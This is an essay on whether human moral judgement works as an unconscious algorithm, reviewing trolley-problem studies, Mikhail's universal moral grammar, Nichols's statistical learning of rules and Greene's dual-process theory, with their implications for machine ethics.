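# Is Human Moral Judgement an Algorithm, and Can People See How It Works? What the Answers Mean for Machine Ethics

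## What it means for moral judgement to be an algorithm

Moral judgement is the mental activity by which a person comes to regard an act as permissible, wrong, blameworthy or required. Cognitive science treats much of mental life as computation, meaning steps that turn one kind of information into another. If moral judgement is also computation, then a series of steps leads from the description of a case to an output, a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong", much as a series of steps leads from two numbers to their sum. Whether people can observe those steps in themselves is a separate question. Whether the steps exist and whether people can observe them both bear on how closely a machine could reproduce human moral judgement.

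Much of the research relies on two invented cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track ahead. A bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track, next to a large man. If the bystander pushes him off, the trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches the five. Philippa Foot started the philosophical discussion of trolley cases in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case.

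Most people judge the two cases differently. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues asked visitors to a website whether the act in versions of each case was morally permissible. 89% said yes for the switch and 11% said yes for the push. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked 70,000 people what the bystander should do. Averaged across countries, 81% would have him flip the switch and 51% would have him push, and in every country more people chose the switch than the push. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, reports the same ordering in all 45 countries of a separate study. The direction of the difference is therefore well established, but its size varies a lot with who answers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues recruited through a website that had gone viral,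 and they estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men.

The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, since one person dies and five live in both cases. People who judge the cases differently cannot always say why. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), a set of lecture slides, quotes a participant in an early trolley experiment who wrote: "Very odd. I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario." When Hauser and colleagues asked people to justify their verdicts, most gave no justification that could account for them.

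Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why people judge the footbridge and switch cases differently. The first is that in the footbridge case the man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect that the bystander foresees but does not need. The second is that pushing the man requires personal force against him, while flipping the switch requires no such force against the victim.

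### Procedures, representations and levels of analysis

In the textbook sense, an algorithm is a finite series of definite steps that turns an input into an output. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which proposes joining moral psychology to the engineering of AI systems, uses the word more broadly to include rules, formulas and processes that adapt through learning. The broad sense suits moral judgement better because it leaves open whether the steps apply a rule, draw on a stored aversion to acts like pushing, or do something else. In this sense, the algorithm is whatever steps lead from the described case to the verdict, whether or not the person knows them.

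The steps of the algorithm operate on representations, which are mental states that stand for something, such as "five people are in danger" or "the death was a means". *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, by the philosopher David Buller, sets out the traditional version of this idea. The system's operations respond only to the form of its internal symbols, just as a pocket calculator manipulates digits without understanding numbers. The symbols count as meaningful because the relations among them mirror the relations among the sentences that interpret them. Some of what a reader represents may not affect the verdict. For example, participants in the 42-country survey read that the bystander was "a man in blue", but it is hard to believe that the colour affected their judgements.

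David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. Despite its name, the computational level describes what problem the system solves and why it solves that problem, not how it computes the answer. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that solve the problem, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a University of Basel teaching page, uses addition as an example. The task is to find the sum of two numbers. A child can do this by counting on from the first number or by adding columns and carrying, and a brain, an abacus or a chip can run either method.

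For the trolley pair, a computational explanation covers which judgement each case receives (switch "permissible", footbridge "wrong", and so on through all the other cases a person could judge) and why a mind would sort acts that way. An algorithmic explanation might be that the reader works out what causes what, marks the death as a means or a side effect, and then weighs that against the number of lives saved. An implementation explanation would identify the brain activity that carries out these steps. Since the same steps can run in different material, a machine without neurons could in principle follow a person's moral procedure. The levels are not wholly independent, though, because according to the University of Basel page, an algorithm is no use as a theory of the mind if biological tissue could not run it.

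Even the top level takes some care, because "moral judgement" may not be one task. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which a woman, Jenny, is welding metal beside a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burnt. Judgements of wrongness depended on what Jenny wanted and believed, and hardly on the result, while judgements of blame depended on the result as well. A theory or machine that captured one of these kinds of judgement would still get the other wrong in some cases.

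### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that moral judgement is an algorithm can mean two very different things. The weak reading is that some computer program could reproduce a person's verdicts. For a finite set of cases this is nearly trivial, because the program could look up each verdict in a table. The table would work equally well if the person had decided every case by tossing a coin, so we can't infer from its success how the person reached the verdicts. The claim gains some content when the cases are open-ended. Nobody can list in advance every situation a person might face, so the program must produce verdicts it does not store. Even then, a philosopher who thinks moral judgement follows no general principles could accept the claim without much discomfort.

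On the strong reading, the mind itself makes moral judgements by carrying out identifiable steps on mental representations. The legal scholar John Mikhail holds a view of this kind, and *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* describes his aim as a formal account of the unconscious processes that generate moral intuitions. The strong reading could be false of a person even if a program reproduced all of that person's verdicts.

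Buller has precise terms for the gap. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, their intermediate states correspond one to one and follow one another in the same order. He borrows an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The obvious guess is that it returns whatever it receives. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. One rule that fits all six results is

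(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

because the long product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The rule predicts 727 for an input of 7, and suppose that the computer duly returns it. The programmer may still have written the last term as (2n − n) instead of n. No input will ever expose that difference. Only the states between input and output differ.

Two procedures for judging trolley cases can also agree on some cases and differ on others. One person's procedure might condemn a sacrifice whenever the death is a means, and another's whenever the killer uses personal force. They would agree about the switch and the footbridge, just as the obvious guess and the long formula agree up to 5. But they can differ on the loop case, where the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley would kill them if the body of the one worker did not stop it. The death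 there looks like a means, but nobody uses personal force. In the 42-country survey, average support for acting in the loop case was 72%, between the figures for the other two. Neither rule would give that result if everyone followed it strictly. Perhaps different people follow different rules, or both features matter. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues add that many people find it difficult to decide whether the worker's death is intended or merely foreseen.

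Other pairs of procedures give the same verdict in every possible case. Suppose an act is permissible only if it saves more lives than it takes and does not use anyone's death as a means. One mind could check the numbers first and another could check the means first, and they would always agree.

Flanagan thought a difference of that sort did not matter, and was willing to count every such equivalent description that fits the evidence as a genuine explanation. Buller replies that the descriptions are incompatible hypotheses about what happens inside the machine, so they cannot all be true. Buller seems right if the subject is the human mind, but an engineer who only wants the verdicts can side with Flanagan.

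Evidence about the steps has to be indirect, such as how long people take to answer. In a 1966 experiment that Buller cites, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they scanned it in memory. But the digit's position in the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that they scanned to the end even after finding it, although stopping would have been more efficient. So the neatest procedure that fits a set of verdicts is not necessarily the one a person uses. Buller also argues that timing evidence can decide between rival procedures only if the kinds of state in the model correspond to kinds of brain state, so he wants research on the models and on the brain to proceed together.

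The steps in moral judgement can also come in an unexpected order. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes a study by Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he does not care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. One plausible explanation is that people sometimes reach a moral verdict before they decide whether the act was intentional, although most philosophers had assumed the opposite order.

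### What people might know about their own judgement

Introspection is a person's first-hand access to their own mental processes. It differs from inferring what one was thinking from what one did, which an onlooker could do just as well. People easily confuse the two, even in their own case. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Joshua Greene retells an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among identical items on display. They tended to prefer the items on the right, but they explained their choices by the items' features.

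There are at least four things people might know about their own moral judgement: the verdict, the features that moved them, the weight of each feature, and the steps that combined the features. Someone who finds the push wrong ordinarily knows that they find it wrong. They might also know that the physical shove bothered them, but have no idea that the man's role as a means did too. The weights determine, for instance, how many lives it would take to outweigh the shove. *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, a review article, describes how researchers use mathematical models to identify such hidden components of a decision. As for the steps, the person may have added up considerations for and against, or may have stopped at the first forbidden feature and ignored the rest.

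A person can know one of these without knowing another. They could report the features and weights correctly and still be wrong about the steps, because adding everything up often leads to the same verdict as stopping early. Guglielmo similarly distinguishes the information that guides moral judgements from the processes that generate them, and compares this to the difference between the direction someone travels and their mode of transport.

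This affects how much any one experiment can show. If researchers ask people for the principle behind a pair of verdicts, they test knowledge of features and steps but learn little about weights. If they list the features and ask how much each one counted, they test knowledge of weights, but people no longer have to identify all the features themselves. People can do poorly on the first test and well on the second. Doing poorly on the first also doesn't prove that their judgement was bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do many simple calculations unconsciously, and nobody calls those irrational for that reason.

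### What a machine might match

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers, robots and other automated systems. Such a system could match humans in its verdicts on familiar cases, its verdicts on new ones, its procedure or its reasons.

For familiar cases, the weak claim is enough. Awad, Levine and colleagues give the example of kidney exchange, where there are never enough organs and someone has to decide which compatible patients receive them. Engineers can collect decisions from experts or other people and train a system to reproduce the pattern, without knowing how those people decided.

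New cases are harder. The same paper gives the example of an unknown disease that leaves hospitals short of beds and ventilators. If no past decisions closely resemble the ones doctors now face, copying a pattern may not be enough, and the paper suggests building in the principles and processes people would use to reach a judgement. A system with quite different internal steps could also extend human verdicts correctly, provided that it picked up the right features. But whether a case is familiar or new depends on those same features. A system that learned only from the switch and footbridge cases could judge both correctly whether it grouped the loop case with the first, because both have a switch, or with the second, because a body stops the trolley in both.

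To match the procedure, the machine would have to go through the same steps as a person, or steps that correspond to them. This goal makes sense only if the strong claim is true, and engineers could pursue it only if someone had identified the steps. A psychologist who uses the machine as a model of the mind needs it to match the procedure. An engineer may want this too, because it would give them reason to expect the machine to keep agreeing with people in untested situations, though the machine would also share people's errors.

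Engineers who want a machine to match human reasons have to choose between the reasons people give for their judgements and the reasons that led to them. These can differ. Awad, Levine and colleagues write that people are "only sometimes accurate" when they explain their own decisions. A collection of human explanations supplies only the reasons people give. A machine's explanation can also be wrong. If it condemns the push "because the man's death was a means", its explanation is true only if that feature contributed to its verdict. It could give the same explanation as a person but have reached the verdict in another way.

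## The view that moral judgement applies unconscious rules

Mikhail's theory is a detailed version of the strong claim. He proposes that people unconsciously judge an act roughly as a lawyer would. They work out who did what to whom and with what intention, then apply rules against wrongs such as battery and homicide. He calls the theory universal moral grammar because he models it on Noam Chomsky's account of how people know a language.

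### The analogy with language

A speaker of English can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without having heard it before, and often without being able to say which rule it breaks. Chomsky explained this by proposing that speakers have an unconscious grammar, a finite set of rules that covers an unlimited number of sentences. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the moral sense might be similar. *Against the Linguistic Analogy* (Martin, 2012) traces the suggestion to Rawls's observation that normal adults can make a potentially infinite number and variety of moral judgements, although each has seen only a limited range of human conduct.

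Mikhail turned the suggestion into a research programme. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) adapted three of Chomsky's questions to ask what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. They proposed that it consists of a system of rules and principles that operates on mental representations of actions. They did not assume that people could state those principles.

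The main argument for such a system is that people can judge cases they have never met before, so some general procedure must produce their verdicts. The rules also need features to apply to, and the wording of a case does not supply them. The footbridge story doesn't contain the words "battery", "means" or "consent", so if the verdict depends on such features, the reader must have added them. Mikhail and his co-authors compare this with language, where whether a sentence is grammatical depends on a structure that the listener has to work out from the words.

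The argument is an inference to the best explanation. It supports the claim that people use some general procedure more strongly than the claim that this procedure is a set of rules. It is hard to see how anyone could judge the footbridge case without working out what causes what, but a person might judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones rather than by rules. Mikhail therefore has to show that particular rules predict people's verdicts well. He wants his moral grammar to be what linguists call descriptively adequate, meaning that it correctly describes what people know, and explanatorily adequate, meaning that it also accounts for how they came to know it.

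### From a story to a structural description

In Mikhail's model, the reader first converts the story into a structural description, a representation of the action that contains all the information needed to apply the rules. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* describes the steps of this conversion in order.

1. The reader picks out the relevant descriptions of what the agent does, such as "flips the switch" and "turns the trolley".
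2. The reader puts the events in order of time.
3. The reader works out which events cause which.
4. The reader labels effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
5. The reader assigns intentions. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, good effects count as the agent's ends and bad effects as side effects.
6. The reader checks whether any of the acts is a basic legal wrong, such as battery or homicide.

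Mikhail draws the result as an act tree, a diagram adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1970 theory of action. The tree shows how people do some things by doing others. The bystander turns the trolley by flipping the switch, and saves the five by turning the trolley. These acts form the trunk, which runs from the agent's first movement up to the goal. Everything on the trunk below the goal is a means. Anything the agent causes along the way that doesn't contribute to the goal is a side effect, and goes on a side branch.

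Florian Demont's *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* objects that the fifth step, a presumption of good intentions, turns the pursuit of good into an instinct, so that a person who seeks to do evil appears to have a defective mind. It points out that courts punish people less severely for wrongs that stem from a cognitive defect. The objection seems to read too much into the step. The trolley stories don't give the bystander's motives, so a reader needs some default assumption about them. Making that assumption doesn't commit the reader to a theory of what wrongdoers are like, and the reader can drop it on learning that the bystander hated the man on the bridge.

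The sixth step needs a definition of battery. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) uses one from a standard summary of American tort law, which has five elements: a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, actual harmful contact, no consent from the victim, and no legal privilege such as self-defence. The first three make up the basic wrong, and the last two concern possible defences. Mikhail offers a formal version partly with machine ethics in mind. His earlier work defined battery as unpermitted and unprivileged contact with a person. He came to think this incomplete because it left out the harm and did not make clear that an omission can't be battery.

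The mind then applies the rules to the structural description. *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail's short statement of the theory, uses two of these rules to explain the trolley cases. The first prohibits intentional battery. The second is the doctrine of double effect, under which harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm foreseen as a side effect. In a common formulation, an act that would otherwise be wrong is permissible if four conditions hold: the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no better alternative is available.

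### The switch and the footbridge worked through

The slides for *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* contain Mikhail's act trees for both cases, with a time for each event. The bystander's main act happens at t(0). The letters m, n, o and p stand for unspecified intervals, so t(−m) is before the act and t(+n) is after it.

| Place in the tree | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Flipping the switch, t(0); turning the trolley, t(+n) | Touching the man, t(−m), a battery; throwing him, t(0), a battery; making the trolley hit him, t(+n), a battery |
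| End | Keeping the trolley from killing the five, t(+n) | Keeping the trolley from killing the five, t(+n+o) |
| Side effects | Making the trolley hit the one worker, t(+n+o), a battery; his death, t(+n+o+p), a homicide | The man's death, t(+n+p), a homicide |

In the switch case, the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns. The collision with the one worker comes later and does not help save them, so both the collision and the death go on the side branch. The bystander knows that both will happen but intends neither. Flipping a switch is not wrong in itself, saving five lives outweighs the loss of one, and there is no better option in the story. All four conditions of the doctrine hold, so the verdict is "permissible".

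In the footbridge case, the five are safe only after the trolley has hit the man, so the collision lies on the trunk, between the throw and the rescue. The reader has already labelled the rescue as the end, so the collision must be a means to it, and the presumption of good intentions can't turn it into a side effect. The bystander also has to seize and throw the man first. The story doesn't mention consent, but the reader assumes the man hasn't agreed to any of this. The act is a battery in itself and the bystander intends further harmful contact, so it fails the first two conditions. Saving five lives would satisfy the third, but the doctrine requires all four, so the verdict is "impermissible".

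Even in the footbridge case, the man's death is a side effect, because his body stops the trolley and the five would live even if he survived the collision. This helps Mikhail with an old difficulty for the doctrine of double effect, which is that a bystander who pushed the man could claim to have intended only that his body block the track, not that he die. That excuse fails if the rule concerns battery, because the bystander did intend the contact.

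The model is more specific about what the mind must represent than about how it does so. *Universal moral grammar* places the theory mainly at Marr's computational level. The numbered steps show which information a verdict depends on. Some of them have a natural order, since a person must work out the causes before identifying a means. Evidence about verdicts alone can test the representations and the rules, but it does not settle most of the remaining order.

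### How well the rules fit people's verdicts

Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke reported three experiments in which 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 judged whether various actions were permissible. The verdicts were widely shared, did not depend on gender and agreed with the act trees. *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* reproduces the comparison of the switch and footbridge cases, in which 40 answers gave a chi-squared value of 29.0 for the association between case and verdict. The largest possible value for a two-by-two table with 40 answers is 40, so the verdict depended very heavily on which case people read.

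That result can't show which feature of the cases mattered, since the footbridge case differs from the switch case in several ways. Mikhail therefore designed a closer comparison. In the loop case, only the one person's body stops the trolley from looping back to the five. In the man-in-front case, a heavy object behind the person would stop the trolley by itself. The bystander touches nobody in either case, but hitting the person is a means of saving the five in the loop case and a side effect in man-in-front. If people's judgements follow the doctrine of double effect, they should condemn turning the trolley in the loop case and permit it in man-in-front.

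The results went in the predicted direction, but the differences were small. May (2014), in the review *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, reports that 62% of Mikhail's participants thought it permissible to flip the switch in the man-in-front case and 48% in the loop case. In the large online study by Hauser and colleagues, which Mikhail co-authored, the figures were 72% and 56%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are only about 15 points, compared with more than 70 points between the switch and footbridge cases. The doctrine should separate both pairs in the same way. The rules also predict that people will judge the act in the loop case impermissible, but only 44% did so in the online study.

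Other researchers have had trouble finding even the small difference. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich used a version of the loop case with injuries in place of deaths, and people judged it no differently from the switch case. Joshua Greene and colleagues modelled their versions of the loop and man-in-front cases closely on Mikhail's. Participants tended to accept the act in both cases, and their ratings on a fine-grained scale did not differ significantly. Waldmann and Dieterich suspect that Mikhail's wording caused the difference. His loop story called the large man a "heavy object" and his man-in-front story did not, so readers may have reacted to the dehumanising description.

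May is reluctant to give up the distinction between means and side effects, with some reason. A study may fail to find a difference only because it was too small, and several experiments with other stories did find that people judge harm as a means more harshly. Those effects were often small too, and in most of the experiments each participant saw both stories in a pair, which can hint at the answer researchers want. Some stories also varied physical contact along with whether the harm was a means or a side effect. May settles on the modest principle that, all else being equal, it is worse to bring about harm as a means than as a side effect. Someone who follows this principle gives the distinction some weight but can still approve of the act in the loop case.

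Mikhail could answer that the rule is strict and that readers differ in how they represent the loop case. Those who place the collision on the side branch would permit the act, and those who place it on the trunk would forbid it. May cites some support for this, in evidence that the distinction between means and side effects influences verdicts by changing whether people think the agent intended the harm. Mikhail's model requires that order, with the judgement about intention coming before the verdict. Knobe's study of the company chairman suggests the opposite order. May suggests that people might distinguish "intending" an outcome from bringing it about "intentionally", and that only the first might affect the verdict.

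There is stronger evidence for the general importance of intention than for the loop result. Liane Young and her collaborators confirmed the pattern from Cushman's welding experiment with a story about Grace, who puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. People tended to condemn Grace if she believed the powder was poison, even when it was sugar and the friend lived. They tended to call the act permissible if she believed it was sugar, even when it was poison and the friend died. A rule based only on results would predict the wrong judgement in both cases.

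It is less clear that battery is the right concept. May notes that the difference between the switch and footbridge cases also appears when the harm is emotional distress or lost money, neither of which is a harmful bodily contact. Mikhail could add other legal wrongs, such as theft. May instead proposes a single broader principle, that an act is worse the more involved the agent is in bringing about a bad outcome. This covers the financial cases and also people's tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. But "involvement" is vague, and psychologists would have to say how to measure it before they could use it to predict verdicts on new cases. Mikhail's definition of battery is narrower and easier to prove wrong.

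### Influences that the model leaves out

The act trees record what happens to people but not who the people are. Martin argues that this makes the model descriptively inadequate, because people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group, and men and women differ in some verdicts. The evidence on gender is mixed. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke found no such difference, and Hauser and colleagues found little variation by gender in a much larger sample. Partiality is a greater problem, because a parent could understand the causes and intentions correctly and still not flip the switch to save five strangers if their own child were on the side track.

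Character seems to matter as well. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, reports six studies, with 2,541 participants in total, on cases where a rule's literal wording conflicts with deeper values. Participants' views of the rule's value and the agent's character affected whether they thought the agent had broken the rule, sometimes against its literal wording. In Mikhail's model, people classify the act before reaching a moral verdict, but these participants seem to have let a moral assessment influence the classification.

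The standard reply again comes from linguistics, where Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker who produces a garbled sentence still knows English. Defenders of moral grammar can likewise say that partiality or a dislike of the agent interferes with the moral system without being part of it. *Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, a more recent defence of the approach, has to address reports that disgust makes people's moral judgements harsher and that subtle cues of being watched make people more generous.

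Demont warns that this reply could make the theory's predictions trivially true. Mikhail follows Rawls in building the theory on "considered judgements", the ones that reveal the underlying competence. But the psychologists who construct the theory also decide which judgements those are, and they could dismiss every verdict that doesn't fit as a performance error. The remedy is to choose the test for interference beforehand. A verdict that changes after a night's sleep is plausibly a performance error. A parent's preference for their own child would survive sleep and reflection, so it probably belongs in the competence, and the grammar would need a rule for it.

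According to Martin, either the grammar contains the wrong rules or grammar is the wrong model altogether. The evidence about partiality favours the first option, which is less damaging, since a linguist who finds that a proposed rule of English is wrong usually replaces the rule. Still, each rule that researchers add to fit known verdicts makes the fit less impressive, unless the rule also predicts new verdicts.

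All of this evidence comes from stories about situations that few people will ever face. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) doubt that artificial dilemmas about sacrificing people engage the same mental processes as everyday moral situations. Their doubt applies to Mikhail's critics as much as to Mikhail, because the failed replications also used trolley problems. But Mikhail's proposed method is broader than his most famous examples, since he recommends collecting intuitions about real and hypothetical cases from criminal, tort, contract and agency law.

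### Whether the rules are innate and specifically moral

Mikhail adapts his second main argument from Chomsky, who argued that the speech children hear contains too little information to explain the grammar they learn. Adults rarely teach young children the doctrine of double effect, and most adults could not state it. Yet children make fine moral distinctions early, so Mikhail infers that much of the moral grammar is innate. May cites studies in which children as young as three judged the switch and footbridge cases differently, four-year-olds took intentions into account, and five-year-olds distinguished harmful acts from harmful omissions.

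Moral judgements that appear early in childhood aren't necessarily innate, because a three-year-old has already heard many prohibitions. Similar verdicts across countries don't settle whether they are innate either, since children everywhere might receive similar lessons. But differences between countries don't rule out an innate moral grammar. Languages differ widely, and Chomsky's theory allows for this by treating the innate part as a set of constraints that experience then fills in.

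Demont has a more specific objection. The model uses a legal definition of battery as touching someone without "express, implied or hypothetical consent", and he finds it hard to imagine what would show that a child tacitly grasps this concept. If the concept is not innate, the child must have learned it from outside, and the theory must explain how. Mikhail has a partial answer in *Any Animal Whatever*, where he separates the basic wrong from the defences. He suggests that humans might share a simple representation of harmful contact with some other animals, while consent and the other justifications might be uniquely human. Researchers could test infants or animals for the simpler representation without testing whether they understand hypothetical consent.

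Another objection is that the brain has no specifically moral system for such rules to belong to. In a brain-imaging study from 2001, Greene and colleagues asked people to judge 25 "personal" dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and 19 "impersonal" ones. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the amygdala, the medial prefrontal cortex and other regions that researchers associate with emotion. Greene concluded that emotion drives people's usual verdicts on these cases. On his view, inherited emotional responses and a general-purpose capacity for abstract reasoning interact to produce moral judgement.

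Mikhail replies that Greene misdescribed his own materials. By a lawyer's standards, 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas describe deliberate battery or murder, two involve rape or sexual battery, and one is a negligent failure to rescue. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas involve battery, and only one of those five involves deliberate battery. Most of the rest concern matters such as fraud, tax evasion and insider trading. The experiment therefore compared violent crimes with mostly non-violent wrongs and policy choices. Violent crimes are more upsetting, but people may be upset because they have already recognised the act as a crime.

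In any case, emotion alone can't produce a moral judgement. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that defenders of moral grammar argue that a moral judgement requires computations over representations of agents and intentions. The mind has to register that the bystander is about to throw a man off a bridge before anyone can feel horror at it. This is a good argument for the early steps of Mikhail's model, but it doesn't show that those steps are specifically moral, because people also track causes and intentions when they watch a football match. Only the last steps, in which the reader applies the prohibitions and the doctrine of double effect, are clear candidates for a distinct moral system. Mikhail is cautious on this point and calls the rules "possibly domain-specific" in *Universal moral grammar*. If general-purpose abilities carried out every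 step, the model would still hold as a description of adult judgement, but the claim of an innate moral faculty would fail.

### Rules learned by statistical inference

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that people follow rules that draw subtle distinctions, but denies that the rules must be innate. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that a child who reasons sensibly about evidence could learn such rules from a few ambiguous examples. Their main case is the distinction between doing and allowing. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it, while a consequence-based rule forbids both. "Don't steal" is act-based, since it does not require anyone to prevent thefts by others.

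The puzzle is how a child could tell which kind of rule an adult has in mind. If a parent scolds a girl for hitting her brother, the scolding fits both a narrow rule against hurting people and a broad rule against letting people get hurt, however it happens. Parents seldom exclude the broad rule by adding that she would have been free to stand by while someone else hit him.

Nichols and colleagues answer with the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. A hypothesis that covers fewer cases gains more support from each example that fits it. Suppose someone rolls a hidden die five times and every result is 4 or lower. The die could have four sides or eight, but an eight-sided die would probably have produced a higher number by now.

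The same arithmetic applies to rules. Suppose that the narrow rule covers four act types: hitting, pushing, biting and kicking. The broad rule covers those four and four ways of allowing harm, such as failing to give a warning or failing to fetch an adult. If the examples a child meets are a random selection from whatever the true rule forbids, each act type has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. For five examples that fit both rules, the comparison is

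(1/4)⁵ ÷ (1/8)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

so the examples favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. The child's earlier expectations count as well. If she began by thinking the broad rule ten times as likely, she should now favour the narrow rule by 32 to 10, or about 3 to 1. She can also change her mind quickly. One clear scolding for failing to give a warning would rule out the narrow rule, because it gives that example a probability of zero.

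The calculation depends on the assumption that the examples reflect what the rule covers. If parents comment only on what they notice, and they notice blows more readily than failures to warn, then repeated scoldings for hitting are weaker evidence about the rule. There is also some doubt about how general the principle is. Peterson et al. (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, call the case for treating it as a law of cognition "far from conclusive".

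When Nichols and colleagues gave people examples of a new rule, people inferred that the rule was act-based from a single violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle alone can't easily explain this. If the narrow, act-based rule covers four types of act and the broader rule covers eight, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants probably expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence, and a nativist will say they were born with this expectation.

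Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn the expectation too. They use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an overhypothesis, which is a belief about what hypotheses of a certain kind are usually like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can draw a single blue marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be blue. Similarly, most of the rules people learn are act-based, so they have good reason to expect a new rule to be act-based as well, and one example is enough to confirm it.

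Nichols has extended the approach to other features of morality. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir used experiments and computational analyses to study parochial rules, which apply only within one group. A rule for one group covers fewer people than a rule for everybody, so if all the examples involve group members, the size principle favours the parochial reading. People could learn such rules without any deep-rooted tribal bias. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found experimentally that people use the degree of agreement about a moral claim as evidence of whether it is true for everyone or only relative to some group.

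In *Rational rules*, Nichols also gives a statistical account of the principle that whatever is not expressly forbidden is permitted. A learner needs some such principle because no list of prohibitions settles whether unlisted acts are allowed. A boy who knows that he may not play in the study still has to work out whether he may play in the hall. Mikhail's model contains the same principle as part of the moral grammar.

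Both theories may therefore be true of the same adult, who could have learned the prohibition of battery as Nichols describes and still apply it to an act tree as Mikhail describes. The doctrine of double effect is a harder test for the learning account than the difference between doing and allowing. A rule against harming people as a means covers fewer acts than a rule against knowingly harming them, so the size principle would favour it if children met only examples of harm as a means. But children also get into trouble for harm they foresaw and did not want, like the boy who knocks his sister over in a race for the swing.

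Statistical learning still requires some innate structure. A learner can compare an act-based rule with a consequence-based one only if she can represent both, so she must already distinguish what people do from what they let happen, and statistical learning does not explain where that ability comes from. However, treating this ability as innate assumes much less than treating a prohibition of battery or the doctrine of double effect as innate. Nichols's account also predicts that people who have mostly met consequence-based rules will come to expect the next rule to be consequence-based too, whereas if the bias towards act-based rules is innate, they should keep returning to the act-based reading, whatever they have learned before.

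## The view that moral judgement comes from learned values and habits

On Nichols's account, a girl whose parents scold her for hitting works out a rule against it. She might instead just learn to feel bad about hitting. Some psychologists think many adult moral judgements rest on such feelings, so that a person could condemn the push in the footbridge case without applying any rule. Joshua Greene developed the idea as a theory about emotion and reasoning. Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett then restated it as a theory about how people learn the values of actions.

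### Greene's dual-process theory

According to Greene, two kinds of mental process contribute to moral verdicts. An automatic emotional process makes people recoil from harming someone at close quarters. A controlled process, which takes time and attention, compares costs and benefits and favours losing one life to save five. Flipping a switch provokes little emotion, so most people follow the comparison and approve, but pushing a man provokes a response strong enough that most people disapprove. The conflict between the two processes would also explain why the footbridge case feels harder.

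Researchers call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and rejection of it "deontological", after theories that judge acts by total welfare and by duties respectively. The labels describe single verdicts, not a person's general outlook. *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?* (Bialek and Terbeck, 2016) describes a pilot study with almost 200 participants. More than 60% said they would pull the lever in the trolley case, but only one said they would kill a patient to give his organs to five others.

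If comparing costs and benefits takes attention, people should do less of it when they are distracted. Experimenters test this with cognitive load, a second task that participants do while judging dilemmas. Greene and colleagues found in 2008 that load slowed utilitarian verdicts but not deontological ones. In other experiments, people gave more deontological verdicts under load or time pressure. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, gave more utilitarian verdicts.

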